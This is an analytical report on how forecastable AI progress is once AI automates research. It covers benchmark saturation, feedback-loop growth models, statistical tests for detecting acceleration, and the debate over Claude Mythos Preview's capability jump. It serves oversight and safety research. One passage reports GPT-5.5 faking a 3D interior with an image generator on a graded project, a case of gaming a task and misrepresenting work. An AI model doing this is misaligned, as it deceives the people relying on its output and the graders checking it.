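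That calculation is easier in hindsight. In early 2026 the record was 4.17%, set by Claude Opus 4.6, or ten successful projects compared with six at launch. A forecaster who extended that small gain on the logistic scale would have predicted about 13% for November. Near the bottom of the curve, a few lucky projects can double the apparent rate of progress, so forecasters have the least reliable evidence just before scores start to rise quickly.

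Combining many tests into one index smooths out some of the jumps seen on single tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the Epoch Capabilities Index was 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Those 4 points are a small step on a scale where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. On Tier 4 alone, the same two models scored 83.0% and 97.6%.

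### Wrong growth rates and new methods

A better scale doesn't help forecasters who assume the wrong growth rate. In the 2021 contest, the MATH record was 6.9% when forecasters made their predictions. They expected it to rise by about 0.7 units on the logistic scale over the following year, but it rose by 2.6. Assuming the wrong growth rate produces misses in the same direction on many tests, and the misses grow with the length of the forecast.

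New methods can produce the same pattern. A reader of Steinhardt's review recalled that the only MATH results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, before developers had models write out their reasoning or choose the most common of several answers. Both techniques later became standard. The forecasters may have estimated a reasonable growth rate for the old way of using models without being able to anticipate the new one. The cause is clearer for o3, a single reasoning model that raised the FrontierMath record by 2.7 units.

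The faulty problems probably account for much of the Tier 4 surprise in 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro held the record in April with 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If models could not score on any of the 19 faulty problems, 38% of the whole set was about 61% of the sound problems, and the original 5% was about 8%. Continuing the rise between those two adjusted scores at the same rate on the logistic scale gives roughly 90% by September. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private, about three more than this trend predicts. The traders on Manifold could not have made this calculation in May, because Epoch AI had not yet published its corrections.

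Leaked answers are a less convincing explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that were private at the time, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

These causes matter to an overseer because forecasters can avoid only some of the errors. They can correct for the shape of the curve with better statistics, and they can revise a growth rate once they have enough new results. But past scores contain no information about a method that nobody has used yet.

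### When a test runs out

Saturation causes the opposite problem, in which ability keeps rising but the score barely moves. Raising a model's ability from two units above a test's difficulty to four adds only ten percentage points to its score, or about four problems on Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, so overseers lost three tests for measuring progress with one release. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

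METR's task time horizon has a ceiling in practice, although it has no maximum score. It is hard to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time unless the model fails a good number of tasks, and METR has only 31 long tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is about a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.5 months. An overseer could not tell from the measurement alone whether the model was well behind the trend or well ahead of it.

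The larger task set of January 2026 was hard enough for the most capable models for less than four months. On 8 May, METR added its warning about estimates above 16 hours. A reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* explains why it is hard for METR to add longer tasks. Timing people on two of its task collections took several researcher-years, and the timings were still incomplete. The writer expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length while the results become less meaningful, partly because most jobs that take people more than 16 hours aren't self-contained.

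The Remote Labor Index has more room to measure progress, but it can't replace METR's measure. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that took professionals longer, so there is no project length at which success falls to 50%. Grading also takes skilled human work. The center built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a building interior with an image generator. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D file and look at the crude model inside.

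Harder tests can at first be as uninformative as saturated ones. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematics problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero, which doesn't show whether those four came close to solving any.

A test is therefore most useful while scores are between roughly 12% and 88%. Scores on Tier 4 passed through that range in less than a year. GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Claude Fable 5 passed 88% the following summer. If automated research doubled the pace of progress, a similar test would be informative for less than six months. Test builders would have to work much faster just to keep overseers as well informed as they are now.

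### Whether automation caused the surprises

Most of the clearest forecasting misses happened too early for automation to be a likely cause. The MATH result of June 2022 and o3's FrontierMath record at the end of 2024 both came before Anthropic's staff worked with coding agents, and the olympiad result of July 2025 came in the first year that they did.

The causes of the 2026 gains are less clear. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited evidence that the model was incapable of research and development in key fields. But it criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. The largest gains on Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index came after Opus 4.6's release. Partial automation may have contributed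 to them, but benchmark scores don't distinguish its effect from those of extra compute and better training methods.

Skilled forecasters badly underestimated AI progress even when people were doing nearly all of the research. The premise that progress is predictable when people do the research holds best for forecasts of about a year, made after a new method has appeared and before the next one arrives.

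Automation could still make the existing problems worse. Besides speeding everything up, AI systems that test many more ideas than people can might find important new methods more often, leaving forecasters less time to learn from each one. How much worse the problems get depends on how much advances in AI improve further research.

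## Why a feedback loop makes forecasts less certain

The premise that feedback from automated research magnifies small uncertainties is partly mathematical, and economists already have an equation that can test it. The equation describes how research effort turns into new ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, such as its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A improves. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes the returns to labour, so doubling E multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stays the same, each doubling of A divides A's percentage growth rate by 2^β.

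While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation the researchers are themselves AI software, and Chan, Winter and colleagues assume that E then grows in proportion to A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many automated researchers can run on the same chips. (They call the assumption potentially questionable for progress that makes AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous.) Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

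dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β = β(r − 1)

Here c is a constant equal to k^λ, and r is λ/β, the returns to research effort. When r is high, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the work.

### Three kinds of growth

The percentage growth rate of A is c × A^ε, so everything depends on whether ε is negative, zero or positive.

- If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. Progress continues, but more and more slowly.
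- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. The formula then diverges, meaning that A goes to infinity, at the time

T* = 1/(ε × g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.386 and ε 0.39. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, or a growth rate of 0.154 a month. With these numbers T* is about 17 months.

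No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing AI research by T*. Researchers have to solve some problems one after another, hardware can run only so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. T* is still a convenient measure of how sharply the formula accelerates.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published such a date in 1960. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three fitted a curve of this kind, with ε equal to 1, to two thousand years of world population. The curve diverged on Friday, 13 November 2026, and implied that the 1960 population would double by about 1993 and again by about 2010. The population had nearly doubled by 1993, so the curve would have looked reasonable for a generation, but the second doubling has still not happened.

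### How much a small error matters

The table shows how the results depend on r when β is 1.01 and the starting growth rate is 0.154 a month. The last column gives the time A takes to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement.

| r | Formula diverges after | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never | 98 months |
| 1.0 | never | 45 months |
| 1.1 | 64 months | 32 months |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 16 months |
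| 1.9 | 7 months | 7 months |

T* is so sensitive to r because it is proportional to 1/(r − 1), and when r is close to 1, a small percentage error in r is a much larger percentage error in r − 1. Near r = 1.386, a 1% error in r shifts T* by about 3.6%. If r is 10% lower, the formula diverges after 26 months, which is 56% later, and if r is 10% higher, it diverges after 12 months, which is 26% earlier. At r = 1.1, lowering r by 10% takes it below 1, so there is no divergence date.

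Errors in the growth rate matter much less under steady exponential growth. A 10% error changes the time needed to reach any target by about 10%. For example, ten doublings take 45 months at the expected rate and 50 months if the rate is 10% lower.

The same comparison gives the predictability horizon, again allowing an error of one doubling in either direction.

| Growth | What forecasters know | Horizon in months | Horizon in doublings |
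|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (r = 1) | growth rate to within 10% | 45 | 10 |
| Accelerating (r = 1.386) | r exactly, starting rate to within 10% | 12 | 4.5 |
| Accelerating (r = 1.386) | starting rate exactly, r to within 10% | 10 | 3 |

Forecasters can predict ten doublings ahead when progress runs at any steady speed, but only three to five when there is feedback. In this model, then, feedback shortens the forecasting horizon by more than speed alone does.

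A feedback loop with r below 1 can make forecasts more certain. At r = 0.8, a 10% error in the starting rate shifts the forecast by less than 0.8 of a doubling, no matter how far ahead the forecast reaches.

When growth accelerates, even the definition of a doubling time affects the forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues also arrive at about 17 months, but for a tenfold increase in the pace of progress. They treated 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling, made each later doubling 76% as long as the one before, and added up nine of them. Li and colleagues show that under this definition, the pace becomes infinite after 19 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the pace becomes infinite after 16.65 months, because growth accelerates during the first doubling, which then takes only 3.9 months. The same published figures can therefore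 give either a tenfold increase in pace or an infinite pace after about 17 months.

### Where the estimates of r come from

Nobody knows r to within 10%. The central estimates of λ and β are averages from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI. The paper defines r as the number of times software quality doubles when research inputs double once. Ho and Whitfill measured inputs by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For outputs, they used existing estimates of how fast software in each field had become more efficient.

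Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models. The 90% intervals for the other two fields were 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, so both included values below 1, at which progress fades. The interval for language models, 1.069 to 3.212, was entirely above 1. But if β and the starting rate stay the same, the formula diverges after almost eight years when r is at the bottom of that interval and after three months when r is at the top.

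Paper counts are a crude measure of research. For example, a count of language papers leaves out work in computer vision, though language models use a technique, residual connections, that owes much to it. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. If compute makes up two-thirds of research inputs, total inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is about 0.96.

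One method gives an r of 1.9 for language models, at which the formula diverges in seven months, and the other gives a value at which it never diverges. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true value is higher than they measured, because they left out academic research, where inputs probably grew more slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that the estimates may instead be too high, because software and compute improved together and some of the gains attributed to research may have been possible only with larger computers.

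The λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives 1 as the upper limit, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's research. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1. But the two exponents were fitted to the same data, so a lower λ would probably come with a lower β.

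The starting rate is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for the main phase of training in small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. With r at 1.386, the formula diverges after 76 months at the lowest rate and 13 months at the highest.

Li and colleagues calculated how the uncertainty in r affects the date at which the formula diverges. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of r, using only the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median date is 17 months away, but there is a 15% chance that the date is more than five years away and a 7% chance that it is more than ten. Overall, this implies a 63% chance that the formula diverges within five years, an 11% chance that it does so later, and a 26% chance that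 it never does. They offer the distribution as an illustration, not as a forecast of AI.

The long tail comes from values of r just above 1. For long waits, the chance of waiting more than t months falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the average wait is infinite, even though the formula always diverges eventually when r is above 1. An overseer could therefore use this model to calculate a median date for an explosion, but not an expected date.

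### Luck in the timing of discoveries

Even forecasters who knew r and g exactly would face some uncertainty, because discoveries arrive at irregular times. In the model of Li and colleagues, each new idea multiplies A by some factor, and the wait for the next idea is random but gets shorter on average as A rises. They prove that with this randomness the threshold stays at r = 1, but the single date becomes a distribution of dates. The table gives their results for r = 1.386 when every idea multiplies A by the same factor.

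| Each idea raises A by | Average date | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress consists of many small improvements, the short and long waits between them cancel out, and the date when AI reaches a given level varies little. If progress depends on a few large breakthroughs, reaching that level could take well under a year or several years.

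In steady growth, luck would average out over time, even if each idea were large. After 100 ideas, the typical error in the elapsed time would be only 10%. Under accelerating growth, later ideas arrive so quickly that they add little to the total time, so the waits for the first few ideas largely determine the date. When each idea doubles A, the first wait alone accounts for about 42% of the variance.

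The date is even less certain when ideas differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date, the spread is smallest when all ideas are the same size. If the average date is 19 months away, the standard deviation is about 7 months when every idea doubles A and, by their formulas, about 9 months in one case where most ideas are small and a few are very large.

The forecast also does not become more precise, in relative terms, as the date approaches. After each idea, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, so the uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the expected time remaining. When each idea doubles A and the average wait is 4.5 months, the 90% range for the remaining time is about 10 to 32 months. Once the average wait has fallen to one month, the range is about 2 to 7 months. The width of the range has shrunk from 22 months to 5, but the top is still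 3.3 times the bottom. An overseer who waited for a narrower range would have proportionally less time left to act on it.

It is hard to say how much luck matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the size of an idea has no direct counterpart in the data. Reasoning models look like one of the large ideas, while most tuning of training code looks like the 1% kind. If AI agents mainly produce more of the small improvements, luck will add little to the uncertainty, most of which will come from not knowing r.

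### Delays in the loop

In the growth equation, feedback is instantaneous, but an improvement takes time to produce better research. Ord calls this delay the generation time and argues that it determines whether growth can diverge.

In Ord's version, AI improves in rounds. However much each round adds, A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. If rounds have a minimum length, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity by then. A can go to infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

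Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms, which have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, could keep shortening them. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one. Ord accepts that the time between model generations could fall a long way but doubts that it could approach zero. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains from rewriting it would probably run out quickly.

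A minimum generation time prevents A from becoming infinite at a finite date, but growth can still be faster than exponential and hard to forecast. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay of three months to the equation. With r at 1.386, the number of doublings A has completed eventually doubles every 6.4 months. That takes 9.4 months if r is 10% lower and 4.9 months if r is 10% higher. A small error in r still has a large effect, and forecasts still fail early.

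Forecasters can't tell from past growth alone which kind of acceleration is under way. Ord imagines a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. A forecaster who knew only the standard equation would conclude that r was above 1 and calculate the date when the measure would become infinite. But the same figures also fit a curve that accelerates forever without ever reaching infinity. Ord adds that behaviour near the borderline between different kinds of growth is "exquisitely sensitive" to small differences, while measurements of AI capability are rough.

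Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would start at the steady pace of human research, accelerate as automation shortens the generation time, and settle at a faster steady pace once the generation time stops falling. Much later, it would level off as AI approaches some limit. On this path, forecasting would be hardest during the acceleration. Afterwards, forecasters could again predict as many doublings ahead as before, but those doublings would take much less time.

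### How strong the loop is now

The equation with r describes full automation, which no company has reached. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that also applies to partial automation. The condition is met if the product of three quantities is above 1.

The first quantity is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. The second is how much each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research productivity. The third is how many ECI points better algorithms add, about 6.5 for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The product of the three exceeds 1 if each ECI point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point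 higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 ECI points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, the result is only 4% per point.

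The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is less certain than the gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold suggests. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the collected estimates, and research inputs still triple, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above even the 15% threshold.

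Forecasts become less reliable well before the loop can sustain itself, and the errors grow fastest as it nears that threshold. Suppose growth in compute and staff alone would produce one unit of progress, and each unit of progress leads to another 0.6 units, roughly the ratio of 9% to 15%. In the long run, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ..., or 2.5 units. If the feedback is 10% stronger than forecasters think, the total is 2.9 units, or 18% more. At a feedback strength of 0.8, the total is 5 units, and the same 10% error raises it to 8.3, or 67% more.

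Acceleration may also come in temporary spurts, because AI will probably help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the compute in training, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by 90%. Total compute falls by 45%, but further work on the same process can save at most another 5% of the original total. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of unevenness to produce growth spurts. A forecaster who had just recognised an acceleration would have to predict when it would end.

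### Whether a shortage of compute would restore predictability

Automated researchers could multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple case where compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third. If compute is fixed, adding labour helps only a third as much as when both grow together, so the effective value of r is a third of the measured one. Even the estimate of 1.9 for language models falls to about 0.6, which means progress slows down rather than accelerating.

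Compute limits software progress more strictly if research labour can't easily replace it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* models this with a parameter, ρ, for how well one input substitutes for the other. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. The post quotes Epoch AI's view that there is no good estimate of how strongly research depends on having both inputs together.

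The maximum speed-up is very sensitive to ρ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, it is 2^(−1/ρ), which is about 6 at ρ = −0.4, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. If compute is scarce and ρ is unknown, forecasters are uncertain about how fast growth could become, rather than about when it would diverge.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to measure how well labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues explain that the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. If researchers can learn enough from small experiments, compute may be much less of an obstacle. Scaling laws already allow some extrapolation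 from small models, and automated research might improve it.

A shortage that held the loop well below the threshold would make AI progress easier to forecast. Errors in the starting rate would stop compounding, as they do at r = 0.8, and progress would depend mostly on compute, which outsiders can partly observe. But overseers would have to know that the shortage had begun to limit progress. Until it did, progress could accelerate as if there were no limit, and early data might not show whether there was one. The limit could also rise, since AI companies with more capable products can earn more and buy more chips.

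Even if AI progress eventually stopped accelerating, overseers might have little time. If it settled at 30 times its present pace, people who can now forecast 45 months ahead could forecast only about six weeks ahead.

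## How early an acceleration can be recognised

Overseers who fail to predict an acceleration could still respond if they recognised it soon enough. The third premise is that the data will not let them recognise it in time. The feedback loop could start to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, or a visible speed-up could take a long time to distinguish from luck.

### Crossing the threshold without a visible change

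Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists count how many people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

A small extra improvement in AI grows from one development cycle to the next if R = aχ/σ is above 1, and fades if R is below 1. Here, a is how much a small improvement could raise the productivity of later research. The share of that gain that survives is χ, since some AI-written work, for example, fails testing or never makes it into the next model. The rate at which research gets harder as AI improves is σ. If a 1% improvement could make research 2% more productive, half of that gain survives, and harder problems lower productivity by 0.8%, then R is 2 × 0.5/0.8, or 1.25.

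Progress changes gradually as R passes 1. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of its expected path. Assume that rising difficulty alone would shrink this lead to 37% of its size in a year, and that an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. By Burtsev's equation, the lead shrinks by about 7% a year if R is 0.9 and grows by about 7% a year if R is 1.1, which means it takes almost 11 years to double. An observer with noisy benchmark scores would be very unlikely to distinguish these cases within a year, even though only the second is self-amplifying.

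Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1 either. If a company doubles its research effort, it meets harder problems twice as fast and gets the benefits of feedback twice as fast, so R stays the same in the basic model. In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence across many tasks, takes 24 years to arrive. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but AGI still arrives almost three years sooner. In another scenario, R rises modestly above 1 and falls back before AGI, which arrives after 13 years without an obvious takeoff. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as forecasts.

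An auditor who examines one company at a time can also miss that the threshold has been crossed. Suppose three companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own research, and each gains another 0.25 from each of the other two through published results, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The group then has an R of 1.1, although no company is above 1 on its own.

Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the parts of R directly, and thinks these measurements might reveal a change before the most visible phase of acceleration. But nobody has measured the parts well yet, and the similar calculation by Cunningham and colleagues can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which plausible figures are used. For now, overseers mostly have to rely on the pace of progress.

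### The best an observer could do

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an observer could recognise acceleration from pace alone, under very favourable conditions. They use their model in which each idea multiplies A, the quality of AI software, by the same factor.

1. The observer starts at a known date and knows the average wait for a new idea at that time.
2. The observer records how long each new idea takes to arrive.
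3. After a number of ideas fixed in advance, the observer calculates how probable these waits would be if progress were steady, with the same average wait throughout, and how probable they would be if each idea had shortened the next wait by a known percentage.
4. The observer makes a single decision between the two.

The question is how many ideas the observer needs to keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed acceleration both at or below 5%. The answer depends on how much each idea speeds up the arrival of the next. If an idea raises A by a fraction h, this speed-up on a logarithmic scale is

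ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

where ε is the exponent from the growth equation, 0.39 with the central estimates. For small ℓ, the number of ideas needed is about

n = (12z²)^(1/3) / ℓ^(2/3)

For a 5% error z is 1.645, so the top of the fraction is 3.19. Li and colleagues call this the cube-root law.

The law follows from how slowly evidence builds up. Steady and accelerating progress predict almost the same first few waits, so those waits provide little evidence for either. After k ideas, the logarithms of the predicted rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait grows as the square of that difference. The total evidence from n waits is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer can decide once this total reaches a fixed level, so the number of waits needed is proportional to 1/ℓ^(2/3).

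If each idea doubles A, ℓ is 0.27 and the observer needs 3.19/0.27^(2/3), or about 8, ideas to recognise the acceleration. After n ideas, the expected time left until the growth formula diverges is e^(−nℓ) of its original length, which in this case is about an eighth. If each idea adds 1% to A, ℓ is 0.0039 and the observer needs about 129 ideas, but these arrive so quickly that about 61% of the time is left.

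Li and colleagues also calculated exact results, again starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Each idea raises A by | Ideas needed (formula) | Ideas needed (exact) | Average time to decision | Average time left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| 100% | 8 | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
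| 900% | 3 | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

The formula is very accurate for small ideas and too optimistic for large ones. When each idea doubles A, the formula says the observer needs eight ideas and has an eighth of the time left, but the correct figures are nine ideas and about an eleventh of the time.

Observers can therefore recognise smooth acceleration fairly early and lumpy acceleration only late. If each idea brings a 1% improvement, the observer can tell that progress is accelerating when new ideas arrive about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If each idea brings a doubling, the observer cannot tell until they arrive more than 11 times as fast. In the smooth case, recognition comes in time for any response that takes less than about nine months, contrary to the premise that it comes too late.

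### How long a response can take

The same model can be used to calculate how late a response can start. When each idea doubles A, there is a 5% chance that the formula diverges within 2.15 times the current expected doubling time. To have a 95% chance of being ready before the formula diverges, a response that takes twelve months therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months (12/2.15).

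The examples start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. At that point, a response can take at most 9.7 months if it is to be ready in time with 95% probability, so it is already too late to start a twelve-month response with that level of confidence. If the overseer first waits for the result of the ideal test, the limit falls to less than four weeks. Even with 1% ideas, only about ten months remain on average after the test, which is too short for a twelve-month response. Overseers with slow responses would therefore have to start before the data could prove that progress was accelerating.

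This deadline applies only if progress really is accelerating as the model assumes, with r known and above 1.

### Why real observers do worse

The ideal observer knows the pace at the start, but real observers have to estimate it from the same data. Li and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that this raises the number of ideas needed by a factor of about 1.59. By the formula, an observer of doublings would then need about 12 and have less than 4% of the time left. With 1% ideas, about 45% would be left.

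The ideal observer also knows how strong the acceleration would be. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of observations can reliably detect it, because very weak acceleration looks the same as steady progress. An overseer has to choose the weakest acceleration worth detecting and accept that the test may miss anything weaker.

The test also assumes that any acceleration began when the record did, and that the observer decides only once. Real overseers don't know when a change might begin, so they keep checking. If they ran twelve independent checks a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year even if progress were steady. A stricter standard for each check would lower that chance, but overseers would then take longer to recognise a real acceleration.

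Outsiders also can't tell when individual ideas were found. They see papers and new models, and a model may combine hundreds of small improvements made over several months. Grouping ideas into releases can only discard information, so smooth progress inside a company may be almost as hard to recognise from outside as lumpy progress. Real observers have some information that this analysis leaves out, such as how much compute companies buy and what their staff say about using AI. This information helps most when observers disagree about the cause of a speed-up.

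### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 overseers had to interpret what looked like a real acceleration. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic began using its internal capabilities index, the AECI, to look for changes in the pace of progress. It fitted one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen release and another to the scores from that release onwards, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It included only models that had set a new high score.

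The answer depended heavily on where the second line began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the slopes behind Anthropic's lowest and highest ratios.

| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the second line covers only the two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the company had finished the same model two months later, the gain would have been spread over four months and the speed-up would have been about 2.1 times. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for it. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, the size of the bend varied significantly.

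Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1 point above the old trend line. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was the best evidence against a general acceleration, but it didn't change the measured speed-up ratio, because the ratio counts only new highs and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview.

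### Three explanations for the jump

One explanation is that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. Opus 4.7, a smaller model released at about the same time, showed no comparable jump, which fits this explanation well. But Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 calculations to train. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, so the training run may have been unusual only for Anthropic.

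Chance is another possibility. Todd points out that one uncertain result should barely change the estimated trend, and that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may have just caught up. When outsiders converted Anthropic's scores to that index, Mythos Preview was on the industry-wide trend, even though it was ahead of Anthropic's own.

AI may have made Anthropic's researchers much faster, which is the explanation that matters most for the feedback loop. Todd thought this less likely than a large training run or chance. In February, the researchers' median estimate of the boost from Opus 4.6 was about twofold. In April, they estimated the boost from Mythos Preview at about fourfold, but that help came too late to explain how Anthropic had built Mythos Preview.

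How much this labour uplift speeds up progress is disputed. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. This implies that the pace of progress grows with roughly the 0.4th power of uplift, so the twofold boost from Opus 4.6 would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, well short of even the lower measured speed-up of 1.86. Anthropic thought uplift had even less effect, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift its staff reported. Greenblatt's figures imply that less than a sixfold uplift would be enough, so the two disagree about how close Anthropic was to doubling its pace.

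Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews with the company that AI had given them no significant help. Anthropic withheld the details because the research was sensitive, though it told external reviewers more. Most overseers therefore had to rely on the company's account of the most direct evidence about what caused the gains.

Even Anthropic's own staff found it hard to judge what AI had contributed. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had independently produced a major research result. Anthropic followed up these claims and found that each contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

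These explanations predict different results for later models, which would stay a fixed distance above the old trend line after a single large training run, return to it after a lucky result, and rise further above it if a feedback loop were strengthening. Telling the explanations apart therefore requires waiting for more models.

### What later models revealed

In May Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Claude Mythos 5 set a new high score in June. Anthropic reported that it was about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, and took this as a sign that progress was not accelerating further.

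That result is good evidence against the most dramatic reading of April, that the pace had risen 4.28-fold. A rise that large should have widened the gap above the old line by more than eight points in two months, whereas a 1.86-fold rise should have widened it by only about two. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about four points either way, so the June result could not rule out a near-doubling of the pace.

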